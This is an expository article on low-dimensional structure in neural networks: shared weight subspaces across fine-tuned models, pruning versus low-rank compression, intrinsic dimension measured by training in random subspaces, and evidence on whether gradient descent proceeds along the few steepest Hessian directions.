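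The reuse test covered nine tasks that weren't used to build the subspace. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how far a generated answer overlaps with a reference answer. The tasks' own adapters scored 73.7. Adapters projected onto a subspace built from 50 others scored 55.8, and the score rose to 66.1 with 150 adapters, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. So the shared directions carry over to new tasks, but finding them takes a few hundred adapters. In a separate control, projecting onto the leftover directions worked far worse, which confirms that the leading directions matter, as expected of the directions with the most variance.

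On five vision transformers outside the collection, projection onto 16 directions lowered average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%. Kaushik and colleagues also trained new image classifiers by adjusting only about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy came within three points of full training on four datasets, but on a set of flower photographs it was 90.1%, compared with 98.8% for full training. They had built the subspace for this training from only four or five models.

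### Shared directions or a shared parent?

Most of these models derive from the same few base models, which could explain the result without any universal subspace. Suppose a base model's weights form a vector of length 100, and each of 500 fine-tuning runs moves it by 1 in an unrelated direction. The line from the origin through the base model still captures 10,000/10,001, or 99.99%, of every model's squared length. Subtracting the average removes this effect from a variance plot but not from the accuracy tests, because the reconstruction adds back the average, which is close to the base model.

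This objection came up within days of the paper's release. In a Hacker News thread that lukeplato started in December 2025, a commenter called modeless pointed out that the "500 Vision Transformers" were fine-tuned versions of one base model, and doubted that their similarity was surprising. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) had made a similar but narrower claim that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned one image generator more than 60,000 times, each time to add a different person's face, and modelled the resulting weights as a subspace, which they presented as a space of versions of that one model.

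The tables that Kaushik and colleagues publish compare the projected models with fully trained ones but omit a baseline that would take little compute. For the vision transformers, it would be the base model's unchanged weights with each task's own final layer. For the Mistral adapters, it would be Mistral with no adapter. A harder test would build the subspace from models fine-tuned from one base model and use it to reconstruct models fine-tuned from another base model that started from different random weights.

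The collections also contain closely related models. About 120 of the roughly 200 GPT-2 models listed come from a single uploader and belong to one series, GPT2SP, whose model names differ mainly in the software project they refer to. Several vision transformers have names that suggest runs of one experiment with different learning rates or dropout settings. Near-duplicates make the leading directions look more dominant than they would in a varied sample.

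### Networks trained from scratch

Testing whether a claim holds regardless of initialization requires networks that start from different random weights, but these networks can learn the same neurons in a different order. Swapping the two neurons of a layer with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves the network's function unchanged, but it turns the layer's list of weights from (1, 0, 0, 1) into the perpendicular list (0, 1, 1, 0). Two networks that learned the same thing could therefore appear to share nothing. Guth and Ménard therefore aligned the networks before comparing them. *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports that, in a range of layers of VGG-type networks, the leading directions of the aligned weights appear to be the same across different sets of natural images.

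Kaushik and colleagues avoided alignment in their ResNet-50 test by cutting the weights into kernels, the patches of weights that link one input channel to one output channel, and looking for patterns common to all nine networks. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights, so the space they compress has only nine dimensions. When they built the basis from eight networks and kept 80% of the variance, the ninth network scored 77.9% on average, against 81.0% for the originals. It scored 80.9% when they kept 95% of the variance, but only 56.7% when they kept 60%.

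This is evidence of shared structure. Random kernels would need eight of the nine directions to reach 80% of the variance, whereas these kernels needed fewer than two on average, and a basis from other datasets worked almost as well as one that included the target. But the result applies to only part of the network. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 × 3 kernels, containing 11.3 million weights, and another 12.1 million weights in 1 × 1 kernels, which mix channels without using neighbouring pixels. A 1 × 1 kernel is a single number, so this method cannot shorten it. The 2.1 million coefficients that Kaushik and colleagues count at the 80% threshold can't include those weights. Adding them brings the total specific to the network to about 14 million numbers, equal to 61% of its convolutional weight count. The finding fits the smoothness that Denil and colleagues relied on. How networks combine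 channels is a separate question, which neuron order does complicate.

The other from-scratch tests are weaker. For StyleGAN2, Kaushik and colleagues again used patterns within 3 × 3 kernels, replacing 9 of the 13 layers that have such kernels. Average image quality hardly changed, but individual images differed from the originals by about 10% of the brightness range at a typical pixel. The only from-scratch test on ordinary weight matrices used the 3D generators. The average distance between their output and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, and it varied very widely between shapes.

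Kaushik and colleagues leave controlled experiments that separate these influences to future work. They also prove that two networks trained on the same kind of data will end up with similar subspaces if each layer's dominant weight directions match the directions in which its inputs vary most. They say it is an open problem whether training produces this match in general nonlinear networks. On current evidence, the subspace shared by the fine-tuned models is best interpreted as a property of models derived from the same base model.

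### Pruning

Pruning compresses a layer by setting individual weights to zero. A layer that is easy to prune can be hard to compress by lowering its rank, and vice versa. For example, the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix is 99.9% zeros but has full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has rank 1 but no zeros.

The simplest way to compress a layer is to delete its smallest weights. Better methods also use a sample of real inputs to adjust the weights that remain. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8 and 0.4 on two inputs that are always equal. Deleting the 0.4 cuts the neuron's total by a third. Deleting it and raising the other weight to 1.2 leaves the total unchanged, so the second weight is redundant for these inputs. SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) makes such corrections layer by layer. It can remove at least half the weights of large language models in one pass, without retraining and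 with little loss of accuracy.

Removing half the weights saves less than half the memory, because the computer must also record which weights remain. With 16 bits per weight and one extra bit to mark each position, a layer with half its weights removed takes 9 bits per original weight, or 56% of its original size. Low-rank factors have no such overhead, and *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2025) reports that matrices in large language models can often be written in low-rank form, but to an extent that varies from matrix to matrix. A single compression rate for a whole model would therefore compress some matrices too much and others too little.

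### Did the network need its size?

Garg and colleagues compressed VGG networks with between 9 and 20 million parameters, and found that on CIFAR-10 they all needed about 2.5 million. The compressed VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19 had accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other. This doesn't show that 2.5 million parameters would have been enough from the beginning, because each compressed network started its fine-tuning from factors of the fully trained weights, so its accuracy also depended on the larger network's training. Garg and colleagues did not test this by training networks of the same small shapes from random weights for the same number of passes.

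Their numbers allow a rough comparison. ViT-L/16 has about 300 million parameters, so the compressed version has about 76 million, and it scores 79.5%. An uncompressed ViT-B/16, with 86 million, scores 80.9%. In this case, training a large network and shrinking it gave no advantage over training a smaller one, though the two differ in shape and perhaps in how well their training settings suited them. A different architecture or dataset could give the opposite result, and compression alone cannot predict which result to expect. That requires experiments that restrict a network before training, such as training a sparse subnetwork from the start.

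## How many random directions are enough to train a network?

A simple way to restrict a network before training is to let its weights move only along a few directions chosen at random. Random directions carry no information about the data, unlike the dictionaries of Denil and colleagues, so good results cannot come from a clever choice of directions. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) used this method to estimate how many degrees of freedom a task requires.

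### Training inside a random slice

Li and colleagues write the full list of D parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random D × d matrix. Each column of P is a direction in parameter space with length 1. Training begins at z = 0, so the network starts from ordinary random weights. Every step changes all D weights, but only by a combination of the columns of P.

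The two-parameter network that should output 2 for the input 1 starts from w = v = 1. If the random direction is (0.6, 0.8), then w = 1 + 0.6z and v = 1 + 0.8z, and training changes only z. The loss has slope −1 along both w and v at the start, so its slope along z is −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4, and gradient descent raises z. The output reaches 2 at z ≈ 0.59, where w ≈ 1.36 and v ≈ 1.47, so training z alone is enough in this example.

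Training fails along other directions, such as (0.71, −0.71), where one weight falls by as much as the other rises and the output never exceeds 1. About 61% of random lines through this starting point contain a point with zero loss.

### Counting constraints

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a problem of 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which a solution can move and remain a solution. If s is the dimension of the set of solutions, the intrinsic dimension d_int satisfies

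D = d_int + s

which here gives 1,000 = 10 + 990. Ten random directions turn the problem into ten equations with ten unknowns, which almost always have a solution. Nine directions leave one unknown too few. When Li and colleagues ran the experiment, solutions first appeared at ten directions.

The match is exact because the solution set is flat and unbounded. In the two-parameter network, the solutions form the curve vw = 2, so D = 2, s = 1 and the intrinsic dimension should be D − s = 1. However, 39% of random lines miss the curve because it bends away from them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a random subspace of the right size may not intersect a solution set of arbitrary shape.

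Real networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so Li and colleagues counted a network as a solution if it reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained network. They trained each network in random subspaces of increasing size and recorded the smallest size at which it met this threshold.

### The measurements from 2018

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension | Share of parameters |
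|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST digits | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 | 3.2% |
| MNIST, labels shuffled | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
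| CIFAR-10 photographs | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | SqueezeNet (convolutional) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |
| Balancing a pendulum | fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Atari Pong, from the screen | convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Storing its 750 trained numbers and the two random seeds that regenerate θ₀ and P takes 3.2 kB, compared with 793 kB for all 199,210 weights. This saves only storage, because the network still computes with every weight when it runs.

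Li and colleagues then trained 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 neurons each. The number of parameters varied by a factor of 24.1, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and noise may explain much of that. They concluded that each extra parameter adds one dimension to the set of solutions without changing the number of constraints.

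The rows with shuffled pixels show that the measurement depends on how well a network suits its task. Li and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random order. A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so its intrinsic dimension stayed at 750. LeNet relies on neighbouring pixels being related, and its intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400.

With 500,000 random directions, SqueezeNet reached 34.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 55.5% after normal training. Each run took six or seven days on four graphics processors, and Li and colleagues ran out of time before finding the threshold.

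### What the same network can memorise

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks that normally generalise well can also memorise a whole training set with randomly assigned labels. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must store them one by one. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) note in their review of such work that networks can do this even when training penalises large weights.

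Li and colleagues found that their largest fully connected network, with 959,610 parameters, needed about 750 random directions to classify real MNIST digits. With random labels on the 50,000 training images, it needed 190,000 directions to get 90% of the labels right. This test uses accuracy on the training images because random labels for new images cannot be predicted. The same network can therefore represent functions that take about 250 times as many directions as digit recognition, so the low figure for real digits reflects the regularity of the task rather than a limit on the network's capacity.

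The network needed fewer directions per label as the number of random labels grew. It needed 90,000 directions to memorise 5,000 labels (18 per label), 130,000 to memorise 25,000 (5.2 per label), and 3.8 per label to memorise all 50,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the network reuses some of the same computations for many labels, but they leave the interpretation open.

### What counts as good enough

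The 90% rule is lenient. A network with 99% accuracy on MNIST makes one error in 100 images, while a restricted version could make about 11 and still meet the rule. Li and colleagues also tried to measure how many directions a network needs to match the baseline fully, but the number varied widely. It could be close to D when the baseline was very well tuned, or much lower because restricting a network sometimes improves its accuracy slightly, enough to match the baseline.

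The measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the accuracy a network must reach. In the sweep of 20 MNIST networks, every network had to reach the same 90% accuracy. A similar sweep on CIFAR-10 covered networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 12.2. Their intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of 5.0 when each had to reach 90% of its own normal accuracy, but by only 1.52 when all had to reach 50% accuracy. A 20-layer ResNet with 280,000 parameters needed between 1,000 and 2,000 directions to match LeNet's threshold on CIFAR-10, but between 20,000 and 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher accuracy.

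Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, used a stricter test and found that the number of directions needed was not constant. They studied networks that predict the properties of materials from the arrangement of their atoms. A network restricted to fewer random directions counted as successful if its error was at most 10% above the error it reached with as many random directions as parameters. When they increased the parameter count of one network, ALIGNN, from about 86,000 to 1.06 million, the number of directions it needed to predict how strongly materials resist compression also rose about twelvefold, so it remained a roughly constant share of the parameters.

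This evidence comes from three sizes of one network on one task, and the wider networks had to match their own baselines. It still weakens the claim that extra parameters only add redundancy, because the wider networks also needed more directions to train. The 2018 result holds for reaching a fixed, modest accuracy on MNIST. Networks that must match their own best performance usually need more directions as they grow.

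Training on more data can also raise the number of directions needed. Shoaib and Li trained DimeNet++, another such network, to predict the band gap, the energy difference between a material's filled and empty electron states. The number of directions it needed was at most 5% of its parameter count with a tenth of the data, about 20% with a quarter, and 40 to 50% with all of it. Each figure is relative to the accuracy possible with that amount of data, so the target was also harder with more data. On two other tasks, the number did not rise steadily with more data.

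### Could a small network have done the same?

Li and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network with about 750 parameters could do as well on MNIST as a larger network trained along 750 random directions. They trained 1,000 small fully connected networks of random shapes, with one to five hidden layers of 2 to 25 neurons. At most accuracy levels, even the best of these networks needed more parameters than random-subspace training needed directions.

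Part of this gap arises because fully connected networks need many parameters to read the input. The smallest network in the sample has 1,600 parameters, and no fully connected network that reads all 784 pixels can have as few as 750, because even one hidden neuron needs 784 weights. Random-subspace training can use fewer because each of its adjustable numbers affects weights in many neurons, much as in the hashed networks of Chen and colleagues. For convolutional networks, which share weights by design, the gap was smaller and depended heavily on the architecture.

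### Why the chance of success jumps

A single training run shows only whether training succeeds in one random subspace. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, repeated the experiment with new random subspaces and counted how often training reached a target accuracy. They trained two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer ResNet on several image sets, with up to ten runs at each subspace size. For each target accuracy, the share of successful runs rose from 0 to 1 within a narrow range of sizes.

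The position of the jump depended on the starting point and the target accuracy, with higher accuracy requiring more directions. Larsen and colleagues also trained some networks normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting them to a random subspace through the point they had reached. Networks with more of this initial training needed fewer directions to reach high accuracy, except for one convolutional network that gained nothing from it on MNIST. The networks had between 20,500 and 272,500 parameters and trained for only three to five passes through the data, so the experiments are better evidence for the pattern than for the thresholds in fully trained networks.

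A theorem that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988 explains the jump. In a three-dimensional room, a random line through a given point almost surely misses a straight wire elsewhere, but a random plane through that point almost surely meets the wire if the wire is long enough. The plane can meet the wire because their dimensions, two and one, add up to the room's three. The low-loss region of parameter space is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so it has no such simple dimension, and Gordon's theorem provides a substitute.

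Imagine a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point, and project the low-loss region onto it, as a distant hill covers a patch of the horizon. The Gaussian width w of this patch is

w = ½ · E[max ⟨g, x − y⟩]

where x and y are points of the patch, g is a random vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and E is the average over many such vectors. It measures how far the patch typically extends in a random direction. If the patch is a whole unit sphere inside an m-dimensional subspace, w² is about m, so w² can stand in for the dimension. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a random d-dimensional subspace is likely to reach the low-loss region when d + w² exceeds D, and likely to miss it when d + w² falls short of D. Moving closer to the region makes its patch larger, as a hill covers more of the horizon from nearby, and a larger patch lowers the threshold. A stricter target shrinks the region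 and raises the threshold.

The theorem only partly supports this conclusion. It guarantees misses for a region of any shape, but it guarantees hits only for convex regions, which have no gaps or dents. The guarantee of misses is also weak when the threshold is small. In the form that Larsen and colleagues use, it is informative only if d is below the threshold by about 9.5√D. For the MNIST network with 199,210 parameters, that margin is about 4,200, more than the measured threshold of 750. Gordon's inequality therefore explains why a jump occurs but does not prove that this network must fail with fewer than 750 directions.

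### A bowl with 1,000 directions

For a loss shaped like a bowl, Larsen and colleagues derive an explicit estimate. If λᵢ is the curvature along direction i, R is the distance from the starting point to the bottom, and ε is the target loss, the number of random directions needed is at most about

Σᵢ λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε)

A steep direction contributes nearly 1 to this sum, and a shallow one contributes nearly 0.

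Suppose the bowl has 1,000 directions, ten with curvature 100 and 990 with curvature 0.001. Training starts 10 units from the bottom and aims for a loss of 0.5. The low-loss region extends 0.1 units from the bottom along each steep direction and 31.6 units along each shallow one. The ten steep directions contribute almost 10 to the sum. Each shallow direction contributes 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, for a total of 90, so about 100 random directions are enough. The estimate falls to 34 if training starts 5 units away, and rises to 505 if it starts at the original distance but aims for a loss of 0.05. With the original start and target, if all 1,000 directions had curvature 100, the estimate would be 999.9, so training would need nearly as many random directions as there are parameters.

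Random-subspace training can work when the loss is nearly flat in most directions. Larsen and colleagues replaced a small convolutional network with its linear approximation around a trained solution. This approximation has only one low-loss basin. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the approximation and the real network needed fairly similar numbers of random directions to train.

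### Directions chosen with hindsight

A network needs far fewer directions if they are chosen from an earlier training run instead of at random. Larsen and colleagues trained each network normally, recorded its path and found the directions that accounted for most of its movement. They then returned the network to its starting point and trained it again along only those directions, which they call a lottery subspace. Full accuracy took 20 to 60 directions, depending on the network and the data, whereas random subspaces needed hundreds or thousands to come close.

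The number of directions in a lottery subspace is a poor measure of how many degrees of freedom the task needs. The straight line from the starting point to the trained weights contains a full solution, so a single direction chosen with perfect hindsight is always enough. Directions taken from a completed run can replace the full parameter space when the run is repeated, but finding them requires training all the parameters without restriction.

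### Predicting the number in advance

Measuring a threshold means training a network dozens of times, so a formula that predicted it would be useful. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, August 2026) proposes one. It also draws on a theorem for convex low-loss regions that is sharper than Gordon's. For a threshold of 750, the theorem implies that the chance of success rises from below 10% at about 540 directions to above 90% at about 960.

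The estimate of Larsen and colleagues uses only the distance to the bottom of the bowl. Cheng and colleagues add the direction in which the bottom lies. For each possible number of random directions d, they find the number κ that satisfies

d = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

Before training, direction i contributes ½λᵢΔᵢ² to the loss, where Δᵢ is the distance to the minimum along that direction. The formula predicts that a fraction κ/(λᵢ + κ) of each contribution remains at the best point in the random subspace. More random directions make κ smaller, so less loss remains. The criterion is to use the smallest number of directions d for which the remaining loss is at most ε.

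In the bowl above, with the bottom 10 units away and a target loss of 0.5, the answer depends strongly on where the bottom lies:

- If the whole distance is along shallow directions, the starting loss is only 0.05, and the network needs no training.
- If the distance is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, the starting loss is about 50, and 11 random directions are enough.
- If the whole distance is along one steep direction, the starting loss is 5,000, and the network needs 100 random directions, the same number as in the distance-only estimate.

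The last case needs many random directions because a random subspace does not contain the steep direction. To move the weights 10 units along it, training must also shift them a long way along many shallow directions, and the small increases in loss add up. With more random directions, training can cancel more of this unwanted movement.

Cheng and colleagues tested the formula on artificial bowls, where a computer can find the exact best point in each random subspace. Across 30 combinations of curvature and direction, the predicted threshold differed from the measured one by a median of 0.45% and at most 5.4%. Changing the direction of the starting offset, but not its length, changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37. In a separate test on five bowls with evenly spread offsets, the distance-only estimate was too high by a factor of 1.1 to 17.5.

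They then measured the curvature of small trained networks and built bowls from it. In six such cases, the formula was within 1% of the bowl's measured threshold, but this does not test the formula on networks in training. The table compares the bowls' thresholds with those that Cheng and colleagues found by training the actual networks in random subspaces. In both cases, the threshold is the number of directions at which half the attempts succeed.

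| Network and task | Parameters | Threshold in the bowl | Threshold in real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 6,634 | 1,478 | 939 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 19,466 | 431 | 6,144 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1,806,538 | 123 | about 600 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 1,823,908 | 91 | about 3,060 |

The bowls predict that the transformer needs fewer directions for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, but in training it needed five times as many. Several differences could contribute to this mismatch. Except for the MNIST network, training used separate random directions for each layer, which the formula does not assume. For the transformers, Cheng and colleagues could compute the curvature only along directions that accounted for 0.2 to 0.4% of the squared distance to the solution, and they modelled the rest. When they checked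 a few random subspaces against the exact curvature, none succeeded at the predicted size.

The criterion also depends on where the solution lies relative to the starting point, which normally takes a full training run to find. A short trial run can give a rough estimate instead. For the MNIST network, Cheng and colleagues used one to estimate the curvature and the distance to the solution, but not its direction, and the resulting rule gave 2,779 random directions. Every later run with that many directions succeeded, but 2,779 is 42% of the parameter count and about three times the measured threshold, which came from a different kind of random map.

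Thresholds from real training also depend on the training method. On the small convolutional network, SGD needed 1.6 to 2 times as many directions as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Allowing 20 times more excess loss lowered the thresholds by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. Training needs far fewer directions when it starts from a trained model. Fine-tuning a small language model took fewer than 1% as many directions as there were adjustable weights.

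The quality of the baseline had the largest effect on the estimate. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters at first seemed to need only about 6,000 random directions on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the unrestricted network with settings matched to the restricted runs, and it reached a much lower loss than any subspace size they had tried. In a further comparison, they gave both versions 45,000 training images and equally careful tuning. With 1,048,576 random directions, 9.4% of the parameter count, the restricted network classified 90.3% of test images correctly, compared with 90.0% for the unrestricted one. Matching ordinary training therefore took about 175 times as many random directions as the first threshold had suggested.

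## Does gradient descent happen along the few steepest directions?

The best-known evidence that training keeps to a few directions, even when it isn't restricted to a random subspace, comes from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer found that, soon after training starts, almost the whole gradient points along about as many directions as the task has classes. Later researchers reproduced this measurement, but they also found that, after the first few steps, a network makes almost no progress by moving along those directions alone.

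### As many steep directions as classes

In a trained classifier, the loss has strong curvature along a few directions and hardly any along the rest. Levent Sagun and colleagues reported this split in 2016 and 2017, and Gur-Ari and colleagues showed that the number of strongly curved directions follows the number of classes. A small network trained on the ten handwritten digits had ten large Hessian eigenvalues. When they relabelled the same images as even or odd, only two eigenvalues were large.

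For a task with k classes, the k steepest directions span the dominant subspace, and the directions at right angles to it form the bulk subspace. The steep directions also involve weights outside the last layer, which has one output per class. In a digit-classification network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the steepest direction involved weights in every layer. Its entries for the last layer were only about four times as large as typical entries for the first.

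That network has 89,610 parameters, so its dominant subspace has 10 dimensions and its bulk subspace has the other 89,600. A vector in a random direction would have, on average, about 0.01% of its squared length in the dominant subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained the network with SGD and repeatedly computed the gradient over the whole training set. The share of the gradient's squared length in the dominant subspace started small and quickly rose close to 100%. The same happened in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

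Finding the steepest directions takes a lot of computation, so for other settings they used a quicker measure. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg, the Hessian multiplied by the gradient:

gᵀHg / (‖g‖ · ‖Hg‖)

Multiplying the gradient g by the Hessian H scales each part of g by its curvature, which nearly erases the part in the bulk. If most of the gradient lay in the bulk, the overlap between g and Hg would therefore be small. Gur-Ari and colleagues estimated that a vector entirely inside the dominant subspace would have an overlap of about 0.87 rather than 1, because the dominant curvatures differ from one another.

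The average overlap ranged from 0.86, for networks fitting random labels, to 0.99, for a network fitting a noisy sine curve. A convolutional network trained with Adam averaged 0.89. The overlap is not the same as the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the dominant directions. If the bulk had exactly zero curvature, that share would be at least the square of the overlap, so an overlap of 0.86 would guarantee a share of only 74%.

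After about 100 steps of training, the subspace spanned by the ten steepest directions also stayed much the same for a long time, although the individual directions sometimes rotated quickly within it. The subspace spanned by the next ten steepest directions was less stable.

### From alignment to a claim about learning

For a small step size η, a gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If 95% of ‖g‖² lies in the dominant subspace, a step along only that part of the gradient should achieve 95% of the reduction. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from this that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

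Their claims were more cautious than their title. The argument assumes that the loss is nearly linear over one step, and they noted that training on the projected gradient could change the later course of training and needed further study. They also worked out an example in which the inference does hold, a classifier with no hidden layers trained on data in which all examples of a class are identical. The loss is then exactly flat in every direction outside the dominant subspace, so the gradient lies entirely within that subspace.

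### Training on one part of the gradient

Song, Ahn and Yun ran the missing experiment in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* (2025). They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Each network first trained with ordinary SGD until a running average of its alignment with the dominant subspace passed 0.95. From that point they compared three ways of continuing:

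- ordinary SGD
- dominant-only updates, which project each SGD step onto the dominant subspace
- bulk-only updates, which remove the dominant part of each step and keep the rest

They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step. They measured alignment as the length of the gradient's dominant part divided by the length of the whole gradient. At an alignment of 0.95, the dominant part holds 90% of the gradient's squared length, and the bulk part is still 31% as long as the whole gradient.

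Dominant-only updates stopped lowering the training loss, while bulk-only updates lowered it about as well as ordinary SGD, even though they discarded most of each step. The weights stayed close to where they were at the switch with dominant-only updates, but moved much further with the other two methods. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the transformer, so both still had a lot of room to improve.

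The steep directions do matter at the very beginning of training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) varied when the switch happened for a digit network. When they switched at step 30, dominant-only updates kept lowering the loss until about step 50 and then stalled, and bulk-only updates were slower than SGD during this phase. When they switched later, the results matched those of Song and colleagues.

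### A valley with two parameters

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two parameters:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently down along y towards the minimum at (0, 0). The x axis is the dominant subspace and the y axis is the bulk. To imitate SGD, they split the loss into two equally likely batches, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, whose average is L. Training starts at (1, 1) with a step size of 0.0001.

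Full-batch gradient descent on L multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at every step. After 100 steps, x is about 0.00003 and y is 0.99. The gradient (1000x, y) is then about (0.03, 0.99), so it points almost entirely along y.

SGD also pushes x up or down by 0.01y at every step, depending on which batch it draws. These pushes typically keep x about 0.023 from the valley floor. The gradient is then about 23 along x and 1 along y, so 99.8% of its squared length lies in the steep direction. Over 10,000 steps, x moves back and forth for a total of about 63 units but stays near zero, while y falls from 1 to about 0.37.

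The example also shows where the argument from the slope fails. Judging by the slope alone, while y is still near 1, movement along x should lower the loss by about 0.0526 per step on average, and movement along y by only 0.0001. However, the random pushes move the weights up the steep walls, which raises the loss by an average of 0.0526 per step. The two effects cancel, so the only lasting progress is the 0.0001 along y. If training switches to dominant-only updates at step 100, y stays at 0.99 and the loss hovers around 0.75, whereas ordinary SGD lowers it to about 0.10 by step 10,000.

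Bulk-only updates work less well in the valley than in the real networks. They freeze x at its value at the switch. If that value is 0.023, x adds about 0.26 to the loss for the rest of training. In the real networks, the sideways jitter probably added much less to the loss. The learning rates were small enough that the loss fell almost steadily under SGD, so freezing the jitter did little harm.

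### Noise and overshooting

If noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should remove the alignment. Song and colleagues switched the digit network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, and the alignment quickly fell to about 0. The opposite switch quickly raised it to about 1. With small learning rates, the two methods still took the weights along nearly the same path. The alignment therefore reflects a small offset from the valley floor, and it can be about 0 in one run and about 1 in another when both are learning the same thing in the same way.

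This differs from theoretical results for simpler models. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves that SGD aligns with the top eigenvectors of the Hessian in models with one or two layers. Song and colleagues point out that in those results full-batch descent with small steps also aligns, which did not happen in their own networks, so it is unclear whether the theory applies to ordinary deep networks.

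Alignment also has causes other than noise. On a bowl-shaped loss, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ along a direction with curvature λ. If λ is 2/η, the factor is −1, and the weights jump to the same height on the opposite side of the bowl. In networks trained with large full-batch steps, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021.

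When Song and colleagues trained the digit network with full-batch steps of size 0.1, for which the limit is 20, its largest curvature settled near 20 and the gradient's alignment approached 1, even without batch noise. Dominant-only updates again stalled, while bulk-only updates did as well as the full ones. The same happened with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that seeks flat solutions by taking the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss.

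### Why momentum and Adam help

Most people train networks with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, or with Adam, which usually includes momentum. With these methods the update no longer points along the gradient, so Song and colleagues measured its movement along the gradient's dominant part and along its bulk part. They divided each movement by the length of the corresponding part to get an effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent, both rates equal the ordinary learning rate.

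The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of training the transformer with full batches. The learning rate was 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

| Method | Effective rate, dominant part | Effective rate, bulk part |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

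Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect of momentum. Momentum was set to 0.9, so each step keeps 90% of the accumulated sum. If the gradient along a direction stays the same, the sum grows to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times a single step. If the gradient changes sign at every step, the contributions mostly cancel, and the size of the sum settles at 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53 times a single step. The measured factors were 8.3 for the bulk and 0.7 for the dominant part, close to the values expected if training moves steadily along the bulk directions and oscillates along the dominant ones.

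Because Adam rescales its steps, only the ratio between its two rates can be compared with gradient descent's. Without momentum, Adam's bulk rate is 14 times its dominant rate. With momentum, its average dominant rate is close to zero. Across the methods and networks Song and colleagues tried, training was faster when the bulk rate was higher. They leave open exactly how momentum and Adam produce these rates.

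### Step sizes that work in one subspace and fail in the other

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, turned the valley picture into theorems for bowl-shaped losses with many directions. For each of the two subspaces there is a largest step size that still lowers the expected loss when training moves only within it. For a single direction with curvature λ, distance c from the bottom and noise variance κ², their formula reduces to

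2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

In the valley, with x at its typical distance of 0.023 and y = 1, the limit along x is 0.0001, which equals the step size in the example. The limit along y is about 0.32. Any step size between the two raises the expected loss along x and lowers it along y. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they projected the updates of real networks.

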